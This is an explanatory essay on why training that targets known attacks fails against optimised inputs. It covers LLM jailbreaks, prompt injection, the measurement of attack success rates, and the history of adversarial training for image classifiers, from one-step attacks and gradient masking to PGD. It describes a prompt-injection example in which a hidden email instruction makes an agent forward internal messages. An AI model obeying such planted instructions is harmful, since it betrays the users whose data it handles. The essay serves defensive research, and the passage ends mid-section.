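# Why defences trained on known attacks fail against optimised inputs, and what adversarial training in computer vision taught

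## Average-case training and worst-case attacks

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to behave as intended when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. The field developed around image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "lorry" to a picture. From 2013 on, researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier assign the wrong label. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, now face the same problem with text. In both fields, an obvious remedy was to collect attacks and train the model to resist them. These models have often scored well on the collected attacks but failed when someone searched for a new one.

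### Safety training and the attacks on it

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A later phase, post-training, turns this predictor into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the aim of that phase as behaviour in line with a written statement of values. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Developers typically train the model on example requests paired with the replies they want, or reward the replies human or automated graders prefer.

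Average-case training works well for ordinary use, but less well against people who want to get round it, even unsophisticated ones. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a model may refuse an elaborate machine-made attack and then comply when someone translates the same request into a less common language or puts it in the past tense.

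A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a user help it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. They place instructions in material the model reads, or in a lower-priority message, and the model follows them when it should ignore them. In Anthropic's example, an email contains a hidden instruction to forward a company's internal messages. When the recipient asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the instruction and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing anything about their owners.

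Attackers can produce either kind of attack in two ways. A person or a script writes a template attack in advance from a known pattern, such as wrapping a request in a fictional story, and attackers reuse it unchanged. To produce an optimised input, the attacker runs a search, scoring many candidates against a model, keeping the better ones, altering them and scoring again. An input counts as optimised if feedback from a model shaped it, whether it is fluent prose or a string of nonsense.

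### Who writes the attack, and whether it adapts

A static test replays a fixed list of attacks, while an adaptive attack is one that a person or a program develops against the particular defence under test. Whether an attack is adaptive is therefore separate from who produces it, and people can optimise attacks as well as write templates.

Attacks written by people can be used in adaptive or static tests. Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI systems, collected prompt injections that contestants had developed against various models. For the July 2026 system card of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic replayed 1,130 of them against the new model. The contestants had adapted their prompts as they wrote them, but the replay was a static test because the prompts were fixed. Attacks found by a search program also become a static test when someone saves them and runs them against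 a later model.

Some cases fall in between. Gray Swan trained an attack program on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones. The attack was optimised, but mainly against models related to the ones being tested.

A person who keeps rewording a request after each refusal is also carrying out a search. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a single loop that covers gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers. The attacker proposes candidates, scores them, selects the promising ones and uses the results to change how it proposes more. People run this loop slowly but bring ideas that the programs lack. Simple programs easily beat people at attacking image classifiers, so this human advantage hardly mattered there. Nasr and colleagues argue that experts still routinely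 outperform automated methods against language models, so a test without human experts can miss the strongest attack available.

### Two kinds of risk

Safety training and adaptive attacks pull apart because they concern different quantities. Ordinary training tries to make a model good on average. Written out, it tries to make the *ordinary risk* small:

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\ell(m_\theta(x),\,y)\,\right]$$

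The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which training adjusts, and $m_\theta(x)$ is the model's output on the input $x$. The correct output is $y$, and the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. $D$ is the distribution that inputs and their correct outputs are drawn from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. A tester cannot average over every possible input but can estimate $R$ from a random sample, and the estimate is not systematically too high or too low.

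An attacker does not draw from $D$. The attacker starts from some input and looks for the most damaging version of it. The *robust risk* is the average of the loss on those versions:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{x'\in N(x)}\ell(m_\theta(x'),\,y)\,\right]$$

The perturbation set $N(x)$ contains the changed versions of $x$ that the defence is meant to withstand, and $x'$ is one of them. For an image, $N(x)$ might contain every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount. The outer average still runs over ordinary inputs, but the inner part is now the worst loss over $N(x)$ instead of the loss on $x$.

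In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) treat the robust risk as a workable stand-in for a stricter measure, the worst loss over all inputs that could occur. Computing the stricter measure would require searching the whole input space and knowing the right answer for every input. The robust risk covers only inputs near known images, where the right answer is already known because a slightly altered image of a cat still shows a cat.

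The definition needs adjusting for language models. Hu and colleagues note that a jailbreak has no label to preserve. The model has to avoid harmful output, whichever prompt elicits it. So $\ell$ measures the harm in the reply, and $N(x)$ may contain rewordings of a request, the request with text added to it, or small shifts in its embeddings. The limits of such a set are much harder to define than they are for pixels.

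The maximum also makes the robust risk hard to measure. A tester has to estimate the maximum using the inputs a particular attack finds, which can only underestimate it. Uesato and colleagues describe the measured risk as biased downwards, and call the gap between it and the true risk the model's obscurity to that attack. From a good score alone, a tester cannot tell whether few damaging inputs exist or the attack missed many of them.

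### One failure in ten thousand

Suppose a model should refuse a request that can be phrased in a great many ways, but it complies with 1 in 10,000 of those phrasings. If the loss is 1 when the model complies and 0 when it refuses, the ordinary risk for this request is 0.0001. If the perturbation set contains every phrasing, the robust risk is 1, because at least one phrasing makes the model comply.

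A tester who draws 200 phrasings at random will see no failures with probability $0.9999^{200}$, or about 98%. At 95% confidence, no failures in 200 tries rules out only failure rates above about 1.5%, which is 150 times the true rate of 0.01%. An attacker who makes 50,000 independent tries will find at least one failure with probability $1-0.9999^{50{,}000}$, or about 99.3%.

A search guided by feedback needs far fewer tries than blind guessing. Suppose the phrasings that work share four features, each of which appears independently in one random phrasing out of ten. All four appear together in one phrasing out of 10,000, so blind guessing takes 10,000 tries on average. If the attacker instead sees a score that rises with each feature present, they can find the features one at a time, at about ten tries each, for a total of about forty. Forty is a best case, because real scores are noisy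 and real features interact. Testing a defence on a fixed list of 200 phrasings involves no feedback, so it can't show how many tries feedback would save an attacker.

Rare failures matter even when no attacker is searching for them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. Replies are partly random, so each query has its own probability $p_i$ of producing a given bad behaviour. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ queries is then $1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$, which rises towards 1 as $n$ grows.

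Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest $p_i$, and Jones and colleagues found that these extremes grow predictably with the number of queries. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest $p_i$ among 90,000, and for misuse 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. This is encouraging for static testing, but the method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and an attacker changes that distribution by searching for inputs that succeed. For misuse, the study considered only attackers who do not adapt.

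### Reading an attack success rate

Most studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack works. If the attacker gets several tries per case, the attack counts as working when at least one try succeeds, so an ASR should be reported with the number of tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of $p=1\%$, where ninety tries raise the success rate from 1% to about 60% without any improvement in the attack.

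Some published comparisons give one attack method more tries than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study drew 392 responses to each request for its own method and kept the one that scored highest for harm, but drew only one response for the rival. If each try has a $p=1\%$ chance of success, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, 50 times each, and got at least one reply judged harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, which used a different judge of success, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on that model.

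The measured success rate also depends on how replies are judged. When Nguyen and colleagues asked a similar Llama 2 model 50 unaltered requests 100 times each, every request produced at least one reply without a standard refusal phrase. The figure fell to 50% when a second language model graded whether the replies gave specific and convincing help, and to about 42% in an informal reading by hand, with some of the remainder being gibberish.

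The formula also assumes that every case is equally hard, which is not true in practice. In Anthropic's July 2026 results, a single injection succeeded against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 20.0% of the time. If the tries had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the second figure would have been 38%. In the later card, Gray Swan's attack program succeeded in 0.3% of its attempts against Claude Sonnet 5. With 200 attempts per scenario, it would have broken about 18 of the 40 scenarios if successes had been evenly spread, but it broke 7. In both sets of results, successes probably cluster in a few weak cases, while most cases are more resistant. The success rate per case therefore cannot be calculated from the rate per attempt alone, and a careful study reports both, preferably for a range of numbers of attempts.

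### What the attacker knows and can spend

A success rate also depends on the threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to know, what they may change and what resources they have. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with the model's weights can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would raise or lower the loss. An attacker who sees output scores, such as the probability of each possible next token, lacks the gradients but can still tell whether a refusal has become slightly less likely. An attacker who sees only the text has the least information, though they can still learn something by reading a refusal closely. Most people who use a commercial chatbot have only this third level of access.

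Researchers disagree about how much knowledge and computing power to grant the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assume a large computing budget and, for the strictest tests, full knowledge of the defence. This follows a long-standing rule in computer security that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its design. Anthropic runs tests in which the attacker optimises on the test scenarios themselves, but calls this threat model deliberately permissive because real attackers rarely know the exact deployment and many failed attempts make it more likely that someone notices. That seems a fair argument about how often attacks will succeed in practice, but it is less convincing where one success is enough or where an attacker can rehearse on a copy.

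### When training on attacks carries over

Suppose a developer adds a thousand known jailbreaks to the training data, each paired with a refusal. The distribution $D$ is now wider, but training still minimises the average loss over it rather than the worst-case loss. The form of adversarial training that lasted in computer vision trains a model on attacks made against it as it learns. Before each update, an inner loop searches the perturbation set for the most damaging input. For images, this search usually uses projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient in small steps and returns to the set after each one.

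Either approach might protect against attacks that were not in the training. Researchers can find out by testing the model on attack methods or examples held out of training. They also need to check for over-refusal, because a model that refuses or abandons harmless tasks can look very robust.

Nasr and colleagues draw on work with image classifiers, which found that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise. Searching for attacks during training does, but only to the kinds of attack the search covers. Hu and colleagues think that even a good search is not enough for language. The robust risk is an average over all the requests people might make, but developers compute it over a finite training set. A model can resist attacks in the neighbourhood of every request in that set and still fail on a plain rewording outside those neighbourhoods.

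## Image classifiers trained on weak attacks, 2013 to 2020

### The first searches

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a neural network give it a label they had chosen. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. They found one for every picture they tried, on every network they studied, and people could hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals.

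Some of their measurements used MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. On a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1, changes found by search, with an average size of 0.058, made a small network misread every digit. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%. Testing with random noise alone would therefore have made the network look robust.

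Adversarial examples also transferred, meaning that images made to fool one network often fooled another that was trained separately. The second network misclassified between 2% and 87% of these images, depending on the pair of networks. An attacker without access to a model could therefore develop attacks using a substitute.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented at a conference in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, because removal might break the file. The attack used the gradient of the detector's score to choose which keywords to add, and 5 to 10 additions got almost every malicious file past a linear detector.

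Neural networks looked much safer in the same test, but only because their scores were almost flat for most malicious files, so the search had no slope to follow and stopped. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, and it began to succeed against them too.

### How small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues had no settled explanation for what they found. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed one that applies even to a simple linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score.

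Take an image of 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, and suppose that every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. An attacker may raise or lower each pixel by 0.1. If they raise the pixels with positive weights and lower the others, every pixel pushes the score the same way, by 0.005. With random signs most of the pushes cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of pixels:

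$$784\times0.05\times0.1=3.92 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{784}\times0.05\times0.1=0.14$$

The chosen signs move the score 28 times as far as random signs typically do, although each pixel changes by the same amount in both cases. If the image scores 2 and the label flips at 0, the attacker succeeds easily, but random noise would have to move the score about 14 times as far as it typically does. The ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it is larger for larger images. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel, the ratio is about 388.

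A neural network has no single list of weights, but its gradient at a given picture plays the same part. The *fast gradient sign method* computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by the full permitted amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that should raise the loss:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x\,\ell(m_\theta(x),y)\right)$$

With $\epsilon=0.25$, this single step made one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misread 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

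Linearity is a less certain explanation for adversarial examples in deep networks. The networks examined in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divide their inputs into many small regions and apply a different linear rule in each. The line from a picture to its adversarial version crossed many of these regions, and one-step attack directions tended to cross more of them than random directions did. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around each picture. The arithmetic above is therefore exact for a linear classifier but only a rough guide for a deep network. The one-step attack also relies on treating the network as linear, which matters for the results of training on it.

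### Training on one-step attacks

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried mixing adversarial examples into the training data and continually replacing some of them. This lowered the error on ordinary digits, but their search for adversarial examples was too slow for larger experiments. The one-step method took little compute, which made adversarial training with a one-step inner loop practical. Goodfellow and colleagues generated new attacks against the current network throughout training and gave ordinary and attacked images equal weight in the loss.

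Adversarial training reduced the error rate on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left it between 86% and 90%, so even a crude search reduced errors far more than random variation did. But the main test used the same kind of attack as the training.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and tested it more severely. They trained networks with a one-step attack that pushes each picture towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, then tested them with that attack and an iterative version that, like PGD, takes many small steps. The table gives the share of pictures the networks labelled correctly, with pixel changes of up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

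| Training | Unaltered pictures | One-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.4% | 29.5% | 0.7% |
| One-step adversarial | 77.6% | 73.9% | 1.5% |

The defence almost solved the problem when tested with the one-step attack, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than one percentage point. The iterative attack, under the same limits on pixel changes, reduced the defended network's accuracy to almost zero. Under a second iterative attack, the defended network was slightly less accurate than the undefended one, at 23.2% compared with 25.9%.

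Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks but found no benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be needed. They noticed that a network trained with changes of one fixed size became robust only to changes of that size, so they chose the size at random for each picture.

### Label leaking

In the same study, Kurakin and colleagues both trained and tested a network with the fast gradient sign method. It labelled 87.0% of attacked pictures correctly but only 76.6% of unaltered ones, so the attack was helping the network. An attack that found the worst permitted change could never raise accuracy, because an attacker can always leave a picture unaltered.

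They called this *label leaking*. The fast gradient sign method uses the correct label to decide which way to move each pixel. Because it makes one simple, predictable change, a network can learn to identify the label from that change. The effect disappeared with an attack that did not use the correct label, and with an iterative attack, whose changes are probably too varied to recognise.

However, hiding the true label from the attack may not be enough to prevent label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect in attacks made without the true label. After one-step training, a step along the gradient could lower the loss instead of raising it. On this account, label leaking is a natural result of one-step training and part of a wider problem with the gradient.

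### Gradient masking

*Gradient masking* occurs when a model's gradient no longer leads a search to damaging inputs, although those inputs still exist. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* why one-step training tends to produce it.

The attack measures the slope of the loss at the original picture and takes one long step in the direction that looks steepest. Training lowers the loss at the point where that step lands. A network can achieve this by becoming robust, so that no picture within the permitted range causes a high loss. It can also achieve this by developing a small, sharp bend in the loss close to the original picture. The slope measured there then points the wrong way, and the step lands somewhere harmless. The training loss falls just as far, but other pictures within the permitted range still cause a high loss.

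Nothing in the training objective favours the robust solution, because the network's parameters affect the attack as well as the response to it. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that Kurakin's team had trained and found several signs that it had weakened the attack:

- On a standard network, the one-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached. On the trained network it reached 7%.
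- One-step attacks computed on the trained network were also less harmful to other, undefended networks. The network had made the attack worse, which is different from learning to withstand it.
- The trained network misclassified 26.6% of pictures when the attack used its own gradient, and about 36% when the attack came from an undefended network. The attacker with less information did better.
- A small random step before the gradient calculation, enough to get past the bend, raised the error from 26.6% to 64.8%.

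Masking also develops as training proceeds. In an experiment in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), one-step and iterative attacks did similar damage early in training on one-step attacks, but the iterative attack did far more by the end. When training used an iterative attack instead, the gap stayed small throughout.

As a possible repair, Tramèr and colleagues added the random step to the training attack on MNIST. The resulting network was more than 90% accurate against the randomised one-step attack, but 18.0% accurate against PGD with 20 steps.

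### Attacks borrowed from other networks

Their remedy, *ensemble adversarial training*, was to generate some of the training attacks on other networks, which they had trained beforehand and then left unchanged. The network in training could not weaken those attacks by distorting its own gradient. Developers could also compute these attacks once and reuse them, which reduced the computation needed for training.

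Tramèr and colleagues tested ensemble training with 20 attacks transferred from networks they had kept out of training. For one type of network, the error under the worst of these attacks was 44.4% without a defence, 34.5% after one-step training and 27.0% after ensemble training. The error on unaltered pictures rose only from 19.6% to 20.2%. Training on precomputed attacks therefore protected against attacks from unfamiliar networks. They also derived a bound on the error under future transferred attacks, but it holds only if those attacks are not much stronger, on average, than the ones in training, a condition that an adaptive attacker tries to break.

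The network came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, in which contestants wrote their attacks without access to the defences. Tramèr and colleagues then released it, and most of the final entries built on it. The overall winner used a different technique to remove adversarial noise. It averaged 95.3% accuracy across all attacks but fell to 11.8% on some. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy randomly changed images before passing them to the released network, and it kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack submitted.

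Ensemble training did not protect against attackers who had the network's weights. It did about as badly as ordinary one-step training against iterative attacks and the randomised one-step attack. The team later added to the paper's abstract that more elaborate transferred attacks had also reduced the accuracy of these networks.

### Three rounds of retesting

Meanwhile, other researchers had proposed many defences that did not depend on adversarial training, and most reported good results. Researchers later attacked these defences in three studies.

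Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. A detector is meant to flag and reject altered pictures rather than label them correctly. They first tested each detector with a strong attack that was not designed to evade it. Where useful, they then used attacks tailored to the detector, assuming an attacker who knew either all its parameters or only how its developers had trained it.

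Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their developers had reported, even against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade them. One detector had caught 99% of simple attacks. It caught 81% of the stronger ones and wrongly flagged 28% of unaltered images. Attacks tailored to the detectors got past all ten. Five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

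Another detector shows most clearly why training on known attacks was not enough. Its developers trained the network to recognise adversarial examples as a separate class. On MNIST, it detected 98.5% of new adversarial examples made without knowledge of the defence. When Carlini and Wagner used the same attack method directly against the defended network, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed against an undefended network. An attacker without access to the defended network's parameters could train a substitute on different data and create adversarial examples against it, which then fooled the defended network 98% of the time.

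Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack did not always work. One detector ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged pictures whose labels kept changing. They first combined the network and the detector into one target for the search in the obvious way, but gradient descent worked poorly on that target, and the detector still caught 60% of the attacks. They then looked for the cause and built a different target. If they had stopped at the first attempt, they would have recorded the defence as partly successful.

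*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all claimed to be robust against attackers with full access to the model. The study excluded defences with mathematical guarantees, and also ensemble adversarial training, which was claimed to protect only against attackers without that access. Seven defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from the defence's design. Of these seven, they broke six completely and one partly, while staying within the limits on pixel changes set in each defence's paper.

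Athalye and colleagues chose their methods according to how each defence disrupted the gradient. Where a defence cleaned the picture with an operation that had no usable gradient, they ran the cleaning as usual but calculated the gradient with a smooth approximation, in the simplest case as if the cleaning had changed nothing. Where a defence altered the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Where it passed the picture through a long chain of calculations that made the gradient vanish or explode, they rewrote the search in other variables. The six broken defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, not counting any adversarial training their developers had added.

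Of the nine defences, only adversarial training with PGD, from Madry and colleagues, remained substantially robust and lived up to its claims. It labelled 47% of attacked pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The other defence that did not depend on obfuscated gradients was the cascade method, which combined one-step attacks with stored iterative attacks on an earlier network. It labelled only 15% correctly, even though the changes to the pictures were about half as large.

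Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that a tester can check without inventing a new attack. A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, and an attacker without access to the network should not beat one with full access. Random sampling should not find damaging inputs that a gradient search misses. Allowing larger changes to the picture should raise the attack's success rate, which should reach 100% when there is no limit. Kurakin's network had already failed the check on access in 2017.

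By 2020 most developers of defences knew that they should try adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, although the developers of each had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Programs still beat people at attacking image classifiers, but according to Nasr and colleagues, a person usually studied the defence first and then wrote code to search for an attack against it.

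A failed attack proves little about a defence, however the developer built it. Many of the broken defences involved no training on attacks, so a better training method would not have revealed their weaknesses. The retests also do not prove that adversarial training, the 2018 survivor, was secure, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as robust in practice, though with serious limitations.

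### Catastrophic overfitting and the case for cheap training

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that the lesson about training was less absolute than it had seemed. They re-examined one-step adversarial training, which most researchers had given up on, to find out when it failed. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and tested them with a strong PGD attack.

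Plain one-step training gave 85.18% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% under PGD. Starting each training attack from a random point in the perturbation set raised accuracy under PGD to 44.01%, and a slightly longer step raised it to 46.06%. A step twice the size of the permitted change reduced it to 0.00% again.

A reasonably robust network could suddenly lose all its robustness to PGD within a couple of passes through the training data, while doing better against the one-step attack. Wong and colleagues named this *catastrophic overfitting*. They argued that a plain one-step attack changes almost every pixel by exactly the maximum amount, up or down, so the network becomes robust to those extreme changes but stays vulnerable to smaller ones. When they ran PGD on a collapsed network, the damaging changes did tend to be smaller than the maximum. They recovered part of the robustness by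 testing the network during training with a short PGD attack on a small batch of training images and stopping when accuracy dropped. This raised the robust accuracy of plain one-step training from 0.00% to 38.86%.

They concluded that a defender does not need a strong attack during training, and they had unusually good evidence for small networks. On MNIST they used an exact method that can prove no damaging change exists within a given limit, so gradient masking cannot inflate its results. For changes of up to 0.1, the method certified 96.8% of pictures for a network trained with randomised one-step attacks and 96.7% for one trained with PGD.

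Follow-up studies found that the random start was less reliable than this suggested. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reported that, with permitted changes twice as large, training with a random start gave 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for training with PGD. The paper also gives a different explanation for the random start's benefit, which is that it shortens the average change and so keeps the linear approximation behind the one-step attack more accurate. In the experiments in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start only delayed the collapse, from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th.

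*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tests more directly what keeps fast training from collapsing. The experiment removed the random start but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed several times but recovered each time and ended up robust, while training with a random start and no PGD batches broke down after about 15,000 batches.

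A weak attack can therefore be good enough for training, provided it still comes close to the worst input for the current network. A developer cannot tell from the weak attack when that stops being true, so they have to check with a stronger one. Wong and colleagues trained with a single-step attack but tested with a 50-step attack, restarted from ten random points. The collapsed networks would have passed a test that used only the single-step attack.

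## Training image classifiers on the worst input found, and its price

### The min-max objective

One-step adversarial training failed because the search inside it stopped finding damaging inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the goal instead of from an attack. They wrote down what a robust classifier has to achieve, then looked for a search good enough to train towards it. The goal is to make the robust risk as small as possible:

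$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{x'\in N(x)}\ell(m_\theta(x'),\,y)\,\right]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the developer solves the outer minimisation. Mądry and colleagues define the perturbation set $N(x)$ as every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. Problems of this min-max form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who began studying them in 1939.

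If training brought this quantity close to zero, hardly any permitted change could fool the classifier, whatever search method an attacker used. Training on a list of known attacks gives no such assurance. But nobody knows how to compute the inner maximum for a large network. The loss has many separate peaks as the pixels vary, and a search that climbs uphill may stop on any of them. Earlier researchers had concluded that the problem was intractable and settled for a linear approximation, which leads to the one-step attack.

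### The inner loop, step by step

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the search. For each batch of training pictures, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Move each picture to a random point in its perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at that point.
3. Move every pixel a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
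4. Return any pixel that is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have run $K$ times, then update the network on the resulting pictures, with their original labels.

Steps 2 to 4 fit in one line, where $\Pi$ stands for the return to the perturbation set:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{N(x)}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x\,\ell(m_\theta(x^{t}),y)\right)\right)$$

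If a pixel has the value 100 on a scale of 0 to 255 and $\epsilon$ is 8, the attack can change it to any value from 92 to 108. If a step takes it from 107 to 109, the projection brings it back to 108. Because the search recalculates the slope after every step, a small bend in the loss near the original picture can send it in the wrong direction for a step or two but is much less likely to make the whole attack fail.

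The network then trains on the attacked pictures as usual, adjusting its parameters to lower the loss on them. Changing the parameters can also move the worst point, so it isn't obvious that this lowers the maximum loss. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that if the loss varies smoothly with the parameters and there is a single worst point, the gradient of the maximum loss is the gradient of the loss with that point held fixed.

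A small example shows why the worst input can be held fixed when computing the gradient. Take one parameter $\theta$ and an attacker who picks a number $\delta$ between −5 and 5 to maximise the loss $\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$. The attacker's best choice is $\delta=\theta$, which makes the maximum loss $\theta^2/2$. At $\theta=3$, that maximum has a slope of 3. If $\delta$ stays fixed at 3, the slope of the original loss with respect to $\theta$ is also 3. The slopes match because, although the best $\delta$ changes with $\theta$, a small change in $\delta$ near the maximum barely changes the loss.

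In practice, training does not quite meet the theorem's conditions. Common network components make the loss non-differentiable at some points, and PGD finds a local maximum that may not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues point out that the result still holds for a weaker attacker confined to a part of the perturbation set where the maximum PGD found is the highest. An update is therefore guaranteed to help only against that weaker attacker. In their experiments, the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

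### Why random restarts suggested the search was adequate

Adversarial training therefore depends on how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss. To test this, Mądry and colleagues took five pictures from each of two datasets, the MNIST digits and the small CIFAR-10 photographs, and ran PGD on each picture from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different local maxima. Pairs of maxima were about as far apart as random points in the set of allowed inputs, and lay in nearly perpendicular directions from the original picture. Yet their losses were almost the same, and no run found an extreme outlier. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although losses were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

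If nearly all the peaks a gradient search can reach are about equally high, it matters little which one the search finds. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to every attack that relies on gradients alone. They compared this with modern cryptography, which assumes an attacker with limited computing power. They acknowledged that much higher, isolated peaks might exist that gradient methods would rarely find.

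### Accuracy under attack

The MNIST network trained with 40 PGD steps and pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. The CIFAR-10 network trained with seven steps and changes of up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the share of test pictures each network labelled correctly, with the same limits on pixel changes.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
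| One-step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD test | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD transferred from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

With ordinary training, the same CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 95.2% of unaltered pictures but only 3.5% of pictures altered by 20-step PGD. With one-step adversarial training, it correctly labelled 95.1% of pictures altered by the one-step attack and 0.0% of those altered by PGD. The PGD-trained network also passes the sanity checks that one-step training failed, which are that iterative attacks should do more damage than one-step attacks and that attackers with access to the network should do better than those without.

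On MNIST, running the 40-step attack from 20 starting points instead of one lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, and lengthening it to 100 steps lowered accuracy further, to 89.3%. A single run misses some failures because attacks from different starting points can reach similar peak losses, yet only some of them cause a wrong label.

Network size mattered too, because separating whole neighbourhoods of pictures takes a more complicated boundary than separating the pictures themselves. Very small MNIST networks trained on PGD attacks gave every picture the same label, although ordinary training worked on the same networks. On CIFAR-10, a network with layers a tenth as wide reached 79.4% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 43.7% under 20-step PGD.

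Mądry and colleagues also examined the MNIST network and found that training had left only three of the 32 filters in its first layer in use. Each of the three cut off pixel values below some threshold, which removes small changes to dark pixels. Copying the visible features of a robust network does not by itself make another network robust. When the team built such features into networks by hand and skipped the adversarial training, PGD fooled the networks on every test picture.

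The CIFAR-10 result has held up well. The 2018 retest of nine defences put accuracy under attack at 47%, and other teams have since measured similar figures. This is good evidence, though not proof, of lasting robustness to changes of up to 8 per pixel for a little under half of the test pictures. Mądry and colleagues speak of a "guarantee", but it applies only to the exact inner maximum. PGD gives a lower bound on that maximum, so a better search could always find more errors.

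### The cost in computation

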